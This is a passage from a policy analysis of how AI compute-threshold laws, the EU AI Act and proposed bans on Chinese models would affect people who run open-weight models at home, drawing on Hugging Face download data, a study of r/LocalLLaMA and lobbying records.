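In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He did not base the veto on harm to hobbyists. A law designed to meet his objection would probably come nearer to affecting home users than SB 1047 did.

### The laws that followed

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), exactly a year after the veto. It applies to a "frontier developer", a person who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes any later fine-tuning by the same developer, but the operations used to train a finished model do not count toward the total of somebody who downloads it. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

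New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, and companies often make small models by distillation. Later amendments brought the act close to California's SB 53, with the same $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, also puts its main duties on large frontier developers and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. A person with a gaming card and no revenue is not a large frontier developer in any of the three states.

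The EU AI Act covers much smaller models. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations as the sign that a model that can produce text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. Above 10^25 operations, the act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" and adds duties to assess and reduce it.

The guidelines also treat someone who modifies a model as its provider, with duties limited to the modification, if the changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the 8B version of Llama 3.1, that threshold is about 2.4 × 10^23 operations, half a million times what the hobbyist used.

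| Rule | Threshold in operations | Multiple of the hobbyist's job |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, training (and over $100 million) | 10^26 | 208 million |
| SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model (and over $10 million) | 3 × 10^25 | 62.5 million |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 10^26 | 208 million |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | 21 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10^23 | 208,000 |
| EU guidelines, modifying Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 × 10^23 | 500,000 |

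Someone who can't find out how much computing was used to train the original model may use a third of the relevant threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations. The gaming card would need 21 years, but a rented server with eight data-centre chips could finish in about four months, for tens of thousands of dollars. So a well-funded group that publishes derivative models could become a provider in Europe, but one person at home almost certainly could not.

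The act also exempts people who use AI systems for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties on users. Providers of free, open-source models can skip some of the documentation, unless the model carries systemic risk.

### If the developer stops publishing

None of this arithmetic answers the advocates' point that home users lose out too if the law makes companies stop publishing weights.

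Understanding AI describes how this might have happened under SB 1047. Meta can't prevent people from training away its models' refusals, so if it had to vouch for modified versions too, its only safe option might have been to release no models above the threshold. When a law can be read two ways and one reading would be very expensive, a big company's cautious lawyers will plan for that one.

Howard compared a model to a word processor or a web browser, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will do harm with it. He argued that liability for such tools would leave them to big businesses with large legal teams. Hyperdimensional argues that computing would be worse today if a 1984 law had made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with their machines. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, said at a meeting covered by Understanding AI that he would have had trouble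 knowing what the bill required him to do.

These are strong arguments against a duty to guarantee that a model is safe, but the final bill required only reasonable care. It defined "critical harms" as mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million, or something comparably grave, and it excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. A company still had to judge in advance what a court would consider reasonable after a disaster. The state could seek damages and, for a first violation that caused harm, a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training. That maximum would be at least $10 million for any newly trained model the bill covered.

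The bill's final wording counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy that a hobbyist had trained for 50 cents to stop refusing requests. Hyperdimensional nevertheless reads the bill as making developers responsible for other people's fine-tunes. Meta's lawyers could hardly have ignored that possibility, since the developer's safety plan had to describe how its tests dealt with later modifications, with no minimum cost.

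Wiener defended the bill by saying that he supported open source and did not want to shut it down. Mowshowitz, who also defended it, told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped a release, the release should have been stopped. That makes sense for a model that could help kill thousands of people. As Understanding AI objects, it makes less sense for a model that helps some attackers but many more defenders, because the bill did not clearly let a developer count the benefits to defenders.

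The bill might well have discouraged companies from publishing some models, but probably not the ones home users run. Even the largest version of Llama 3.1, which fell short of the threshold, was far too big for a home computer. A company that withheld a covered model could still have published an 8B model. It could also have trained the small model on the large one's outputs. The small model would not have counted as a derivative, because a derivative had to be a copy and a distilled model is a new set of weights. Understanding AI expected the bill to produce a market in which the best models were private and the open ones much weaker. That would hurt startups and researchers first. Whether it would affect home users depends on how much they benefit from the largest releases.

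Meta's withholding of models from the European Union, which a16z cited, affected home users. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its usage policy denied individuals living in the EU and companies based there the right to use the models that could read images. One of those models had 11 billion weights, small enough to run on many home computers. Meta's main dispute was over using Europeans' data for training, not over computing thresholds. The case shows that home users can lose access to a model because of a law with no provisions about them, but it isn't evidence that a threshold of 10^26 operations would have the same effect.

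SB 53 gives companies much less reason to withhold model weights than SB 1047 would have. It requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't hold them responsible for what strangers do with weights they have released. Advocates who apply the indirect-harm argument against SB 1047 to this disclosure law need another reason why a company would stop releasing weights.

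### The proposals to restrict Chinese models

Proposals to restrict Chinese models are different, because most are based on where a model was made. Many home users run Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen family. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) points out that people can run the smaller Chinese models on their own computers, though the larger ones need rented servers.

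The broadest proposal predates the 2026 dispute. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the US Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. The bill would ban the import of AI "technology or intellectual property" developed in China. It has no minimum size and no exception for private use. Violators could face a civil penalty, and wilful violators could also face criminal punishment.

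The bill doesn't mention downloads, and it leaves the details to the Commerce Department. But a file of weights fits its definition of AI technology, and TechInformed (2025) reported that the bill would stop individual Americans from downloading models such as R1, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and fines of $1 million. On that reading, a student with a small Qwen model on a laptop would break the same law as a company running Kimi K3 in a data centre. AGORA's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as proposed. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

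The Trump administration has considered measures that would work through companies. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, describes four from 2025. Officials discussed putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist; issuing a security warning about the labs; using supply-chain rules against Chinese models; and issuing an executive order that would let American companies host such models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who wanted light regulation stopped all four, but Kimi K3 revived interest in restrictions in July 2026.

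The order on hosting could have mattered most to home users. If it applied to a library such as Hugging Face as well as to companies that run models for customers, the library would have had to guarantee thousands of files that it didn't make, and the sensible business decision would have been to delete them. This is the same argument from indirect harm, except that here no size threshold protects small models.

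Blacklisting a lab would affect home users less than it sounds, because the Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may send to a listed company. Axios reports that a listing would in effect cut off American access, but the case of the Chinese company Zhipu suggests otherwise. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, notes that Zhipu is already on the list and that the weights of its newest model are publicly available. A listing might still frighten American companies into dropping a model, including some that host files for everybody else.

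An interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the administration had still not blacklisted any open-weight developer over distillation.

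Proposed sanctions also target distillation. A draft by Representative Bill Huizenga, which Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) described in April, would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copied American models and consider punishing them through the blacklist or emergency economic powers. Techdirt recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television in July that the government could sanction foreign companies for such copying. Sanctions that barred all dealings with a lab might make it illegal to download directly from that lab. However, the 1977 law behind the emergency powers exempts information and informational materials, and it is unclear whether model weights would count.

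Other proposals concern government purchasing and would not affect a hobbyist, who has no federal contract. A bipartisan bill from June 2025 would keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas wanted to include contractors. His July 29, 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary expressed concern about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models (Cotton, 2026), and Semafor reported his request for a ban. A freelance developer working from home might have a federal contract, or a client with one, and would then need to know where every model came from.

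The joint House report of November 20 goes a little further. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts twelve recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The committees also want an American open-weight initiative and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

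One worry in the committees' foreword does apply to hobbyists, namely that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" with no record of its origin. People who merge and compress models for Hugging Face do this all the time, usually openly and for fun. If officials tried to trace every derivative, they would soon reach many individuals. In a July article for the Atlantic Council opposing a ban, a partner at a venture capital firm asked how one would treat an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or a derivative hosted in Europe. The article is about startups and researchers, but both questions arise for home users too.

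As of early December 2026, Americans may still download Chinese open-weight models. Congress has worked on promoting American alternatives as well as on restrictions. In September it advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Future access isn't settled, though, and on December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

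A ban would be hard to enforce against people who already have the files. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called a ban on Chinese open-source models "ultimately impossible" because the weights are freely available online, and said it could raise free-speech problems, according to a CNBC report reposted by Slashdot. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls on published weights can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For home users, the obvious chokepoint is the library they download from. A determined hobbyist would find a copy elsewhere, as people did with the leaked LLaMA in 2023. Most others would probably use whatever the library still offered, and a hobbyist who wanted to obey the law would have to stop using banned models.

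### When the tinkerer is a fair example

The home tinkerer is a fair example of who would be affected by a rule that applies to the file itself, regardless of its size or who holds it. Hawley's import ban is the clearest case of such a rule. The tinkerer may even be a better example than a startup, because an individual would face the same criminal law without a startup's ability to hire a lawyer or pay for an American model. The tinkerer is also a fair example for a duty on libraries to guarantee the models they host, because if libraries deleted the files, everyone would lose access to them at once.

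A tinkerer with a gaming card is a poor example to use against a rule that starts at 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue, or against a ban on what government contractors may use. An advocate who opposes SB 53 or the RAISE Act should talk about the companies that have to comply, and there may be good arguments on their behalf.

Liability for the original developer is harder to classify. The tinkerer belongs in that argument if the developer would respond by withholding models that people can run at home. That prediction becomes more plausible as the threshold falls or if lawmakers replace it with a performance test. It was a reasonable worry about the May 2024 draft of SB 1047. To raise it against the bill that reached Newsom's desk, an advocate would have needed to name a model that home users could run and that the bill gave its publisher a reason to withhold.

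## Platform counts and forum studies: who home users are and what they want

Nobody has counted home users. People can run a model on their own computer without reporting to the companies that host models or make the software for running them, which is part of the appeal. Published figures therefore count accounts, downloads and installations instead.

### What Hugging Face can count

Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, nearly double the number a year earlier. A "user" is an account, which may belong to a hobbyist, an engineer at a bank or a student who signed up for one course and never came back. People can download most models without an account, so some home users won't be among the 13 million.

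Hugging Face also reported that unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17 percent to 39 percent by 2025. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) calculated the share in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, using Hugging Face's records for June 2020 to August 2025. It measures whose models people download, not how much downloading individuals do. The share rises when a bank downloads a model that a hobbyist has compressed, and falls when a hobbyist downloads a model straight from Google.

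| Downloads on Hugging Face | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models published by individuals | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Models published by companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Quantized models | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Mean number of weights | 215 million | 827 million | 1.76 billion | 20.8 billion |

Individuals' share of downloads rose mostly in 2023, after the image generator Stable Diffusion was released and thousands of people began publishing add-ons for it. The share has barely changed since 2024, and a few people account for much of it. In an all-time ranking that ignores downloads of models more than a year old, individuals have 38.7 percent of downloads, and two accounts, Bingsu and lllyasviel, have about a quarter of that. Both are known for image-generator add-ons that other programs can download automatically.

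A better sign of home use is the download share of lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other people's models for the desktop program LM Studio. It received 16.4 percent of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Longpre and colleagues class it as an online organisation, so the 39 percent doesn't include its downloads. Most people who download these files presumably run them on a laptop or desktop, though some of those computers will belong to employers.

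Downloads are a poor guide to the number of people. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the company's servers count requests for certain files in each model's folder. A request for a small configuration file is enough, according to a reply in the company's forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. The ordinary figures also count the same user again for each download, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. An office server that restarts every night could therefore add 365 downloads a year even if nobody used the model.

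Longpre and colleagues removed some of this noise. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models and nearly all the downloads. For many comparisons they also ignored models more than a year old, because forgotten software keeps downloading old models. For instance, one program for running models on servers automatically downloads a small Meta model that hardly anyone uses whenever the program's developers test their code. Even with these filters, a server that restarts and downloads a model again every night would count 365 times a year.

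The downloads that remain are heavily concentrated. The researchers took the 200 most popular models in each of 265 weeks, and the resulting 2,875 different models accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads. Hugging Face's report attributes the same 49.6 percent to only 200 models, but the paper doesn't give that figure. Either way, most people who publish a derivative model have almost no audience. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 113,000 derivative models on the site, and about half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads.

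### Why the average download is so large

The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

A few enormous models can produce this gap. Suppose 98 people download a model with 400 million weights and two people download one with a trillion. The mean is about 20 billion and the median is 400 million, much as Longpre and colleagues found. Their data include enormous models such as DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion weights and had the most downloads of any model created in the last year of the study.

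Neither figure describes a typical home user. A model with 406 million weights would run on almost any computer, but it probably isn't a chatbot. Only about a fifth of downloads in 2025 were text-generating models, and many of the rest were small models that sort documents or label pictures within other software. Most of the very large models that raise the mean need servers.

Longpre and colleagues see a growing inequality between "power users" who can host huge models and typical developers who can't. This is a fair reading if the power users include companies. Hugging Face's report cites a comparison that adjusts for the far greater number of small models available. In it, a typical popular model with 1 to 9 billion weights gets only about four times as many downloads as one with more than 100 billion. Very few homes can run models that large, so a good share of their downloads must come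 from organisations, and some from people who download a well-known model and then find that it won't load.

### Installs, forum members and surveys

Ollama, the company behind the desktop program, announced in July 2026 that its users had doubled since January to 8.9 million developers. Many are professionals, and whole teams are adopting the program, according to the company's press release on Business Wire. Some may not run anything at home, because Ollama also rents its own servers to people whose laptops can't handle a larger model, according to The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers*.

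The press release also mentions almost a million new installs a week. Ollama gained about 4.5 million users in roughly half a year, or some 170,000 a week, so unless growth had suddenly accelerated, most installs went to existing users, to servers or to people who soon stopped using it.

Forum membership has grown quickly too. The Hive Index's *About r/LocalLLM* lists about 279,000 members for that forum, which is separate from the similarly named r/LocalLLaMA. Some 182,000 of them joined in the past year. Joining takes one click and many members never post, but the growth is hard to explain unless a lot more people have become curious about local models.

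If a quarter of Ollama's users run models mainly for their own purposes, they would make up about 2.2 million home users. This estimate is very rough, since the quarter is a guess, and it excludes people who use LM Studio or llama.cpp instead. A few million home users worldwide seems more plausible than 100,000 or 50 million, but a legislator could not get a figure for one state or district.

Surveys could settle this, but recent ones mostly cover work. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), produced by a venture capital firm and two software companies, surveyed more than 1,000 engineers who build with AI. Forty-five percent used open-weight models, and over 90 percent of those engineers also used closed models. Only 5 percent treated the choice between open and closed as a primary consideration, far behind quality. The respondents were mostly founders and professional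 engineers, so the survey gives no share for hobbyists, but it suggests that many people use open weights without caring much about openness.

The programming site Stack Overflow runs a much larger yearly survey, but its question about AI tools has moved further away from home use. Our World in Data notes that the question referred to a developer's "development process" until 2025 and to "your role at work" in 2026. A programmer who runs a model at home every evening but whose employer bans AI would now have to answer no. Respondents are also self-selected, and frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey.

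Even a well-aimed survey question might get unreliable answers, because respondents may not know what a local model is. In *54% AI-Generated and Climbing* (2026), an episode of the web development podcast Syntax, host Wes Bos recalls posting that he had used Claude to take control of his lights. Commenters told him he could have used a local model, but when he asked which one, they named Microsoft's Copilot and free trials, all of which run on someone else's servers. If web developers confuse local and hosted models, a survey of the general public would need to explain what "local" means before asking about it.

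The opposite mistake is to rely only on data from services that sell access to models because they keep good records. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, makes this objection to a usage report by a16z and OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many models. Many small models run on home computers without such a service, so a low share in OpenRouter's data doesn't show that few people use them.

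### How Lee and colleagues read r/LocalLLaMA

The fullest evidence about what home users think comes from the forum r/LocalLLaMA. Lee and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments that its members wrote between March 10, 2023 and January 30, 2025. They removed bots, one-word replies and anything that members had deleted. The full collection had 61,408 different commenters, which is a more useful number than membership because each of them wrote at least one comment.

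There were too many posts to read closely, so the researchers first used software to sort them into topics. It turned each post into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then grouped posts with similar numbers. This gave 56 topics, and the researchers kept 23 relevant to their questions. One of the 23 held the 23,123 posts that fitted no other topic, 44 percent of the collection. Starting from the threads with the most comments, the researchers picked 55 about openness and people's reasons for using open models and 79 about building things. The first author read them, labelled comments by theme and discussed doubtful cases with the rest of the team.

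The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much the first author read. The methods section first reports 134 posts, the sum of 55 and 79, and 2,270 comments. A little later the paper gives 124 posts and 14,813 comments, and the topics listed in the appendix add up to 132 posts. The post counts differ only slightly, but the second comment count is more than six times the first.

The larger comment count is almost certainly the right one for the threads as a whole. Lee and colleagues report that 5,647 people wrote an average of 2.62 comments each in the threads, which comes to about 14,800. Those people couldn't have written only 2,270 comments. The smaller count may cover just the comments that received a label, though the paper doesn't say so.

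How the researchers chose threads matters more than their arithmetic. Threads with hundreds of replies tend to be about contested subjects, which probably makes the forum look more opinionated than it usually is. The researchers also left out threads about particular consumer hardware, and hardware may be what members discuss most. Verum Research's *What 265 Reddit Posts Reveal About the Local LLM Community* (2026), an unsigned analysis of posts from May 2026, found that members were preoccupied with models slightly too big for their graphics cards. It is a weak source, but the finding would be believable to anyone familiar with such forums.

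The forum data leaves out many home users. People who install LM Studio, find that it works and never visit a forum don't appear in it, and they may well outnumber those who do. Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the population, and the discussions are mostly in English. Lee and colleagues could not say how many users were hobbyists, professionals or founders, because 99 percent of those on r/LocalLLaMA had no label beside their name to indicate who they were. Half of the people in the sampled threads had written only one comment there. The collection also stops days after the release of DeepSeek's R1, so it doesn't show how members reacted to the much stronger models of 2026 or to the proposals to ban Chinese models.

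### Reasons to run a model at home

A striking amount of the discussion in the chosen threads is about making things. Lee and colleagues used the label for tinkering 284 times, including 219 for building tools, compared with 129 for privacy and 34 for censorship. These counts show what people discussed in those threads, but not what proportion of home users hold a view.

One member had a model read their news feeds and reorder them by interest before they opened them in the morning. Another, a software developer, wanted to understand the technology early because it seemed likely to threaten developers' jobs. The developer tinkers at home in the evening, but mostly for work reasons, and would be hard to classify as either a hobbyist or a professional. That distinction still matters once a law puts duties on those who sell a service.

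Privacy was the most serious reason for some members. One worked with a model that helped therapy patients talk through their problems, and needed to keep what the patients said off other companies' servers. Others disliked handing over their code and documents to "some American company that's getting rich off my data". In 22 comments, members weighed privacy against convenience, and one predicted that local models would never become popular because casual users care more about convenience.

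Members also wanted a model that stays the same. A company can change a model on its servers overnight, and one early ChatGPT user complained that updates had repeatedly broken prompts that used to work. Another got very different answers to an identical prompt. A model file on a hard disk doesn't change unless its owner replaces it. This is a good argument for open weights in general, and it applies equally to a two-year-old model and the latest release.

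The forum was less enthusiastic about the savings from home use than one might expect. One member had processed 8 billion tokens at home for $20 of electricity, when the cheapest online service would have charged $400, but that comparison leaves out the price of the computer. Another member worked out that a new Apple laptop, running a small model day and night, would take six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices. Lee and colleagues labelled 54 comments as about the advantages of large-scale computing, twice as many as those saying that local use is free. Both members' calculations can be right, because somebody who already owns a gaming PC can experiment for almost nothing, while somebody who has to buy one would usually save money by renting.

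Some members want models without content filters. One compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used unfiltered models for horror stories and for erotic role-play, which some defended as a better outlet than pornography. These uses are also part of what home users do, and they aren't easy with the big companies' products. An advocate addressing a legislature will understandably talk about students or dissidents instead.

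Complaints to model publishers are rather different. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) analysed 662 discussion threads attached to 38 popular models on Hugging Face. Two people labelled the threads separately, and for most of them their agreement was 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most common subject, with 137 threads, was access and licensing, especially for Meta's Llama models, which people had to apply to download. Getting a model to run came next, with 121, and only four threads were about bias or moderation.

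Filters may also matter to people outside Reddit. Liu and colleagues excluded models whose discussions were mainly political, such as a version of R1 that Perplexity had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Their threads also come from anyone who uses the models, including companies. Still, much of what users want from a publisher is basic, such as a working download button and correct instructions.

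The forum's members would like that too. They often complained that open software was hard to install, and one wondered why running a model should be any harder than running Firefox. Lee and colleagues conclude that publishers should make their models work with the popular home programs from the day of release and test the compressed versions themselves. Neither step requires legislation, and a lobbyist for open weights has little reason to ask for them.

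### What members say about regulation and companies

Regulation came up in 85 of the labelled comments, and the ones Lee and colleagues describe are hostile to it. Members suspected big companies were using "safety" as a pretext to get rid of competition. They expected bad actors to do harm with or without open models. They predicted that if a law forced models off Hugging Face, people would get them from less trustworthy places, and one member was uneasy about running files from "a random torrent". Some thought companies were already getting ahead of lawmakers by releasing weights, since a law is hard to enforce once a model is in circulation.

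They also objected to a "kill switch" requirement in California's SB 1047, which they thought incompatible with open release. The final text did not apply the requirement to copies on other people's computers, so they were objecting to something the bill did not contain. Few of them would have read it, and they probably learned about it from the same critics whose letters went to Sacramento. Their agreement with those critics is therefore weaker evidence that the critics had understood them.

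The worry about torrents is more convincing because it comes from experience. Members discussed security flaws in downloaded model files, and they rely on a well-known library to keep out the worst. This is a reason not to make home users look elsewhere for small models they already run, but it has less to do with whether a company should publish a new model that only a data centre could run.

To protect local use, Lee and colleagues recommend that lawmakers look at how people deploy a model, not just how much computing went into training it. Their evidence doesn't clearly support this. A training threshold leaves home users alone if it is high enough, as the American state laws show, whereas a deployment rule could place duties directly on the person running the model. Members who want to be left alone might prefer a high training threshold if someone explained the choice to them.

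Members were much more relaxed about companies than about governments. In 94 comments they discussed openness as a business strategy. They understood that a company may give away a model to sell something else or to stop a competitor from dominating the market, and that Meta had gained from the free software others built around Llama. They didn't resent this as long as both sides benefited. One member asked the others to be a bit more grateful, since Meta owed them nothing.

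This tolerance has a practical basis. One member wrote that training a good model was "no longer something that can be done in a garage" and doubted that open projects with little funding could compete. That is awkward for the Little Tech story of the garage startup, because home users know that they are working with models a big company made and that the company can stop making more.

By May 2026, however, Meta was losing goodwill on the forum, according to Verum Research. Interest in individual models is also brief. Research cited in Hugging Face's report found that interest in a new open model peaked almost immediately and lasted about six weeks on average. Home users as a group have little loyalty to any one company, but they depend on someone continuing to release models they can use.

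Forum members who name the models they use tend to name mid-sized ones. In June 2026 a user of the technology forum Hacker News asked whether anyone had replaced Claude or GPT with a local model for daily programming, and the question drew more than 500 comments. In *Local Coding Models*, Tomasz Tunguz counted the mentions and found that two Qwen models, one with 35 billion weights and one with 27 billion, led with just over half between them. Tunguz is a partner at the investment firm that led Ollama's latest funding round, so he has an interest in local models doing well, and the question attracted people who had tried to switch. But the count fits the complaints about hardware on r/LocalLLaMA.

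### Cooperation without an organisation

Members of r/LocalLLaMA get a surprising amount done without a budget or anyone in charge. Lee and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which somebody posts something useful but unfinished, others point out what is missing, and one or more of them supply it.

Their clearest example is WizardVicunaLM. Its maker published it with a new training method, and commenters immediately asked for other sizes. Without drawing up a plan or signing an agreement, members donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, and shared these in compressed form so that others could run them.

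KoboldCpp, the more stable variant of llama.cpp, began after llama.cpp updates annoyed members by breaking older model files. Members asked the developers to keep those files working, and one experienced member copied the code, which its licence allows, and maintained the copy separately. Members could then choose either version without having to settle the matter by vote.

The same thing often happens on a smaller scale. When one person tested how much compression degrades a model, others ran the same tests on their own machines and added their results. The maker of PocketPal, the phone app, published its code after enthusiastic users asked for it. Members also monitor toolmakers. One told a developer that software should never collect data about its users without their consent. Lee and colleagues classified 26 comments under accountability.

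Home users can correct the people who make their tools. A developer who reads the forum sees their complaints, cares what they think and knows they can switch to a rival program. None of this applies to a trade association that mentions hobbyists in a letter to a senator. Users also can't copy a law and maintain a more stable version, as they can with some software.

This kind of cooperation also has limits in its own field, because it works best when each person can contribute something immediately useful. A llama.cpp developer complained on the forum that too much effort went into training models and too little into the software around them, and that the project felt "chronically understaffed". Everybody there depended on that software, but maintaining it is closer to Olson's problem than training an amusing new model is, because the work is tedious and each user can reasonably hope someone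 else will do it.

Members may not want the forum to become political, either. A popular post there asked newcomers to keep political outrage out of technical discussions, according to 0dev's *Community Reflection on r/LocalLLaMA's Shift from Niche Subreddit to Mainstream AI Hub*, which appears to be an automated summary. The request makes sense for people who come for help with a graphics card, but it would also make the forum a less promising place to recruit for a campaign.

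### Where members disagree

Forum members shared a dislike of regulation but were divided on most other questions. They split almost evenly over whether open or closed models performed better, with 12 comments on one side and 11 on the other. Most comments about role-play approved of it, but a few people found the models too poor at it, and two worried that it might replace real company or distort how users see other people. One member opposed making openness compulsory, arguing that investors would put their money elsewhere and there would be less AI for everyone. Many members used both kinds of model, choosing a local one for sensitive material and ChatGPT for quick questions.

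They were also more divided about risk than the paper's summary suggests. Lee and colleagues write that members saw little risk in people fine-tuning models freely, but in their table 14 comments rate the risks of AI as high and 14 rate them as low. The total for the theme is 20, so some comments presumably received both labels. The comment they quote for high risk is about companies that sell artificial companions, which the writer found isolating and suspected of harvesting data. Someone can hold that view and still want no limits on open weights.

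Lee and colleagues quote no one who accepts limits on publishing the most capable models, but that doesn't mean no home user does. Threads with titles like "Why all AI should be open source and openly available" don't attract many people who disagree, and those who disagree may expect a hostile reception. The researchers also couldn't ask users directly. Someone could run a 27-billion-weight model every day and, without contradiction, think that a model able to help with a biological attack should stay private, but they would have little reason to say so on a forum about getting models to run.

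To find out whether home users would accept limits on model releases, somebody would have to ask them about a specific rule, such as one that limits the release of the largest models but keeps everything that fits on a gaming card free to download. The closest question in the 2026 surveys is Amplify's, about open and closed models at work. Advocates who say that home users oppose every such limit are relying on a forum's general dislike of regulation, and there is even less evidence that home users would accept one.

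## Lobbying, donation and consultation records: the political weight of home users

Political activity is better documented than private computing. In the United States, paid lobbyists have to register, political committees have to name their larger donors, and agencies usually publish the comments they receive. If someone were representing home users in Washington, that person would probably appear in one of these records.

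### What the firms spend on lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government report their spending every quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any Big Tech firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

The table compares Meta with four other firms that signed the July letter on open weights. The 2025 totals come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Most of the first-quarter figures are from the watchdog Issue One, as reprinted by Tech Oversight, which campaigns against big technology companies. The Revolving Door Project, another watchdog, supplies the figure for a16z. The second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and, for Nvidia, from Issue One. A dash means no separate figure was found.

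| Federal lobbying | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29m | $7.1m | $5.99m | $5.9m |
| Microsoft | $9.36m | $2.6m | $2.69m | – |
| Nvidia | $4.9m | $1.3m | $1.25m | – |
| OpenAI | nearly $3m | $1.0m | $1.2m | – |
| a16z | – | $0.66m | – | – |

Lobbying spending by Nvidia and OpenAI probably rose over the summer. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the government watchdog POGO, reports that they and Anthropic spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' figures for that quarter add up to only $4.4 million. POGO evidently counted something those figures leave out, perhaps the fees of outside lobbying firms, so its total doesn't belong in the same table.

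Much of this money has no obvious connection to people who run models at home. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) points out that the largest firms also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, privacy and copyright, and their reports don't divide the total by subject. Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million in 2025, and it had a particular reason to spend more, since export rules stopped it from selling its best chips to China and cost it an estimated $50 billion in sales. Bloomberg Government counted only AI-related work and found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for it that year, but this figure also covers every kind of AI policy.

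Companies are paying on both sides of the argument over AI regulation. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI, and safety standards were among the subjects it lobbied on. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

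The totals are also a poor measure of influence. In the first quarter a16z spent less than a tenth of what Meta did, and only half of the $1.3 million that Axios reported it spent in the third quarter of 2025. Yet Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*, describe the firm as a key adviser on AI to White House officials and Republican congressional aides. Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of the firm, runs the federal government's personnel office. A group can therefore have influence without a large lobbying budget, though a16z is helped by the $90 billion it manages and its former colleagues in the government.

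### Money in the 2026 elections

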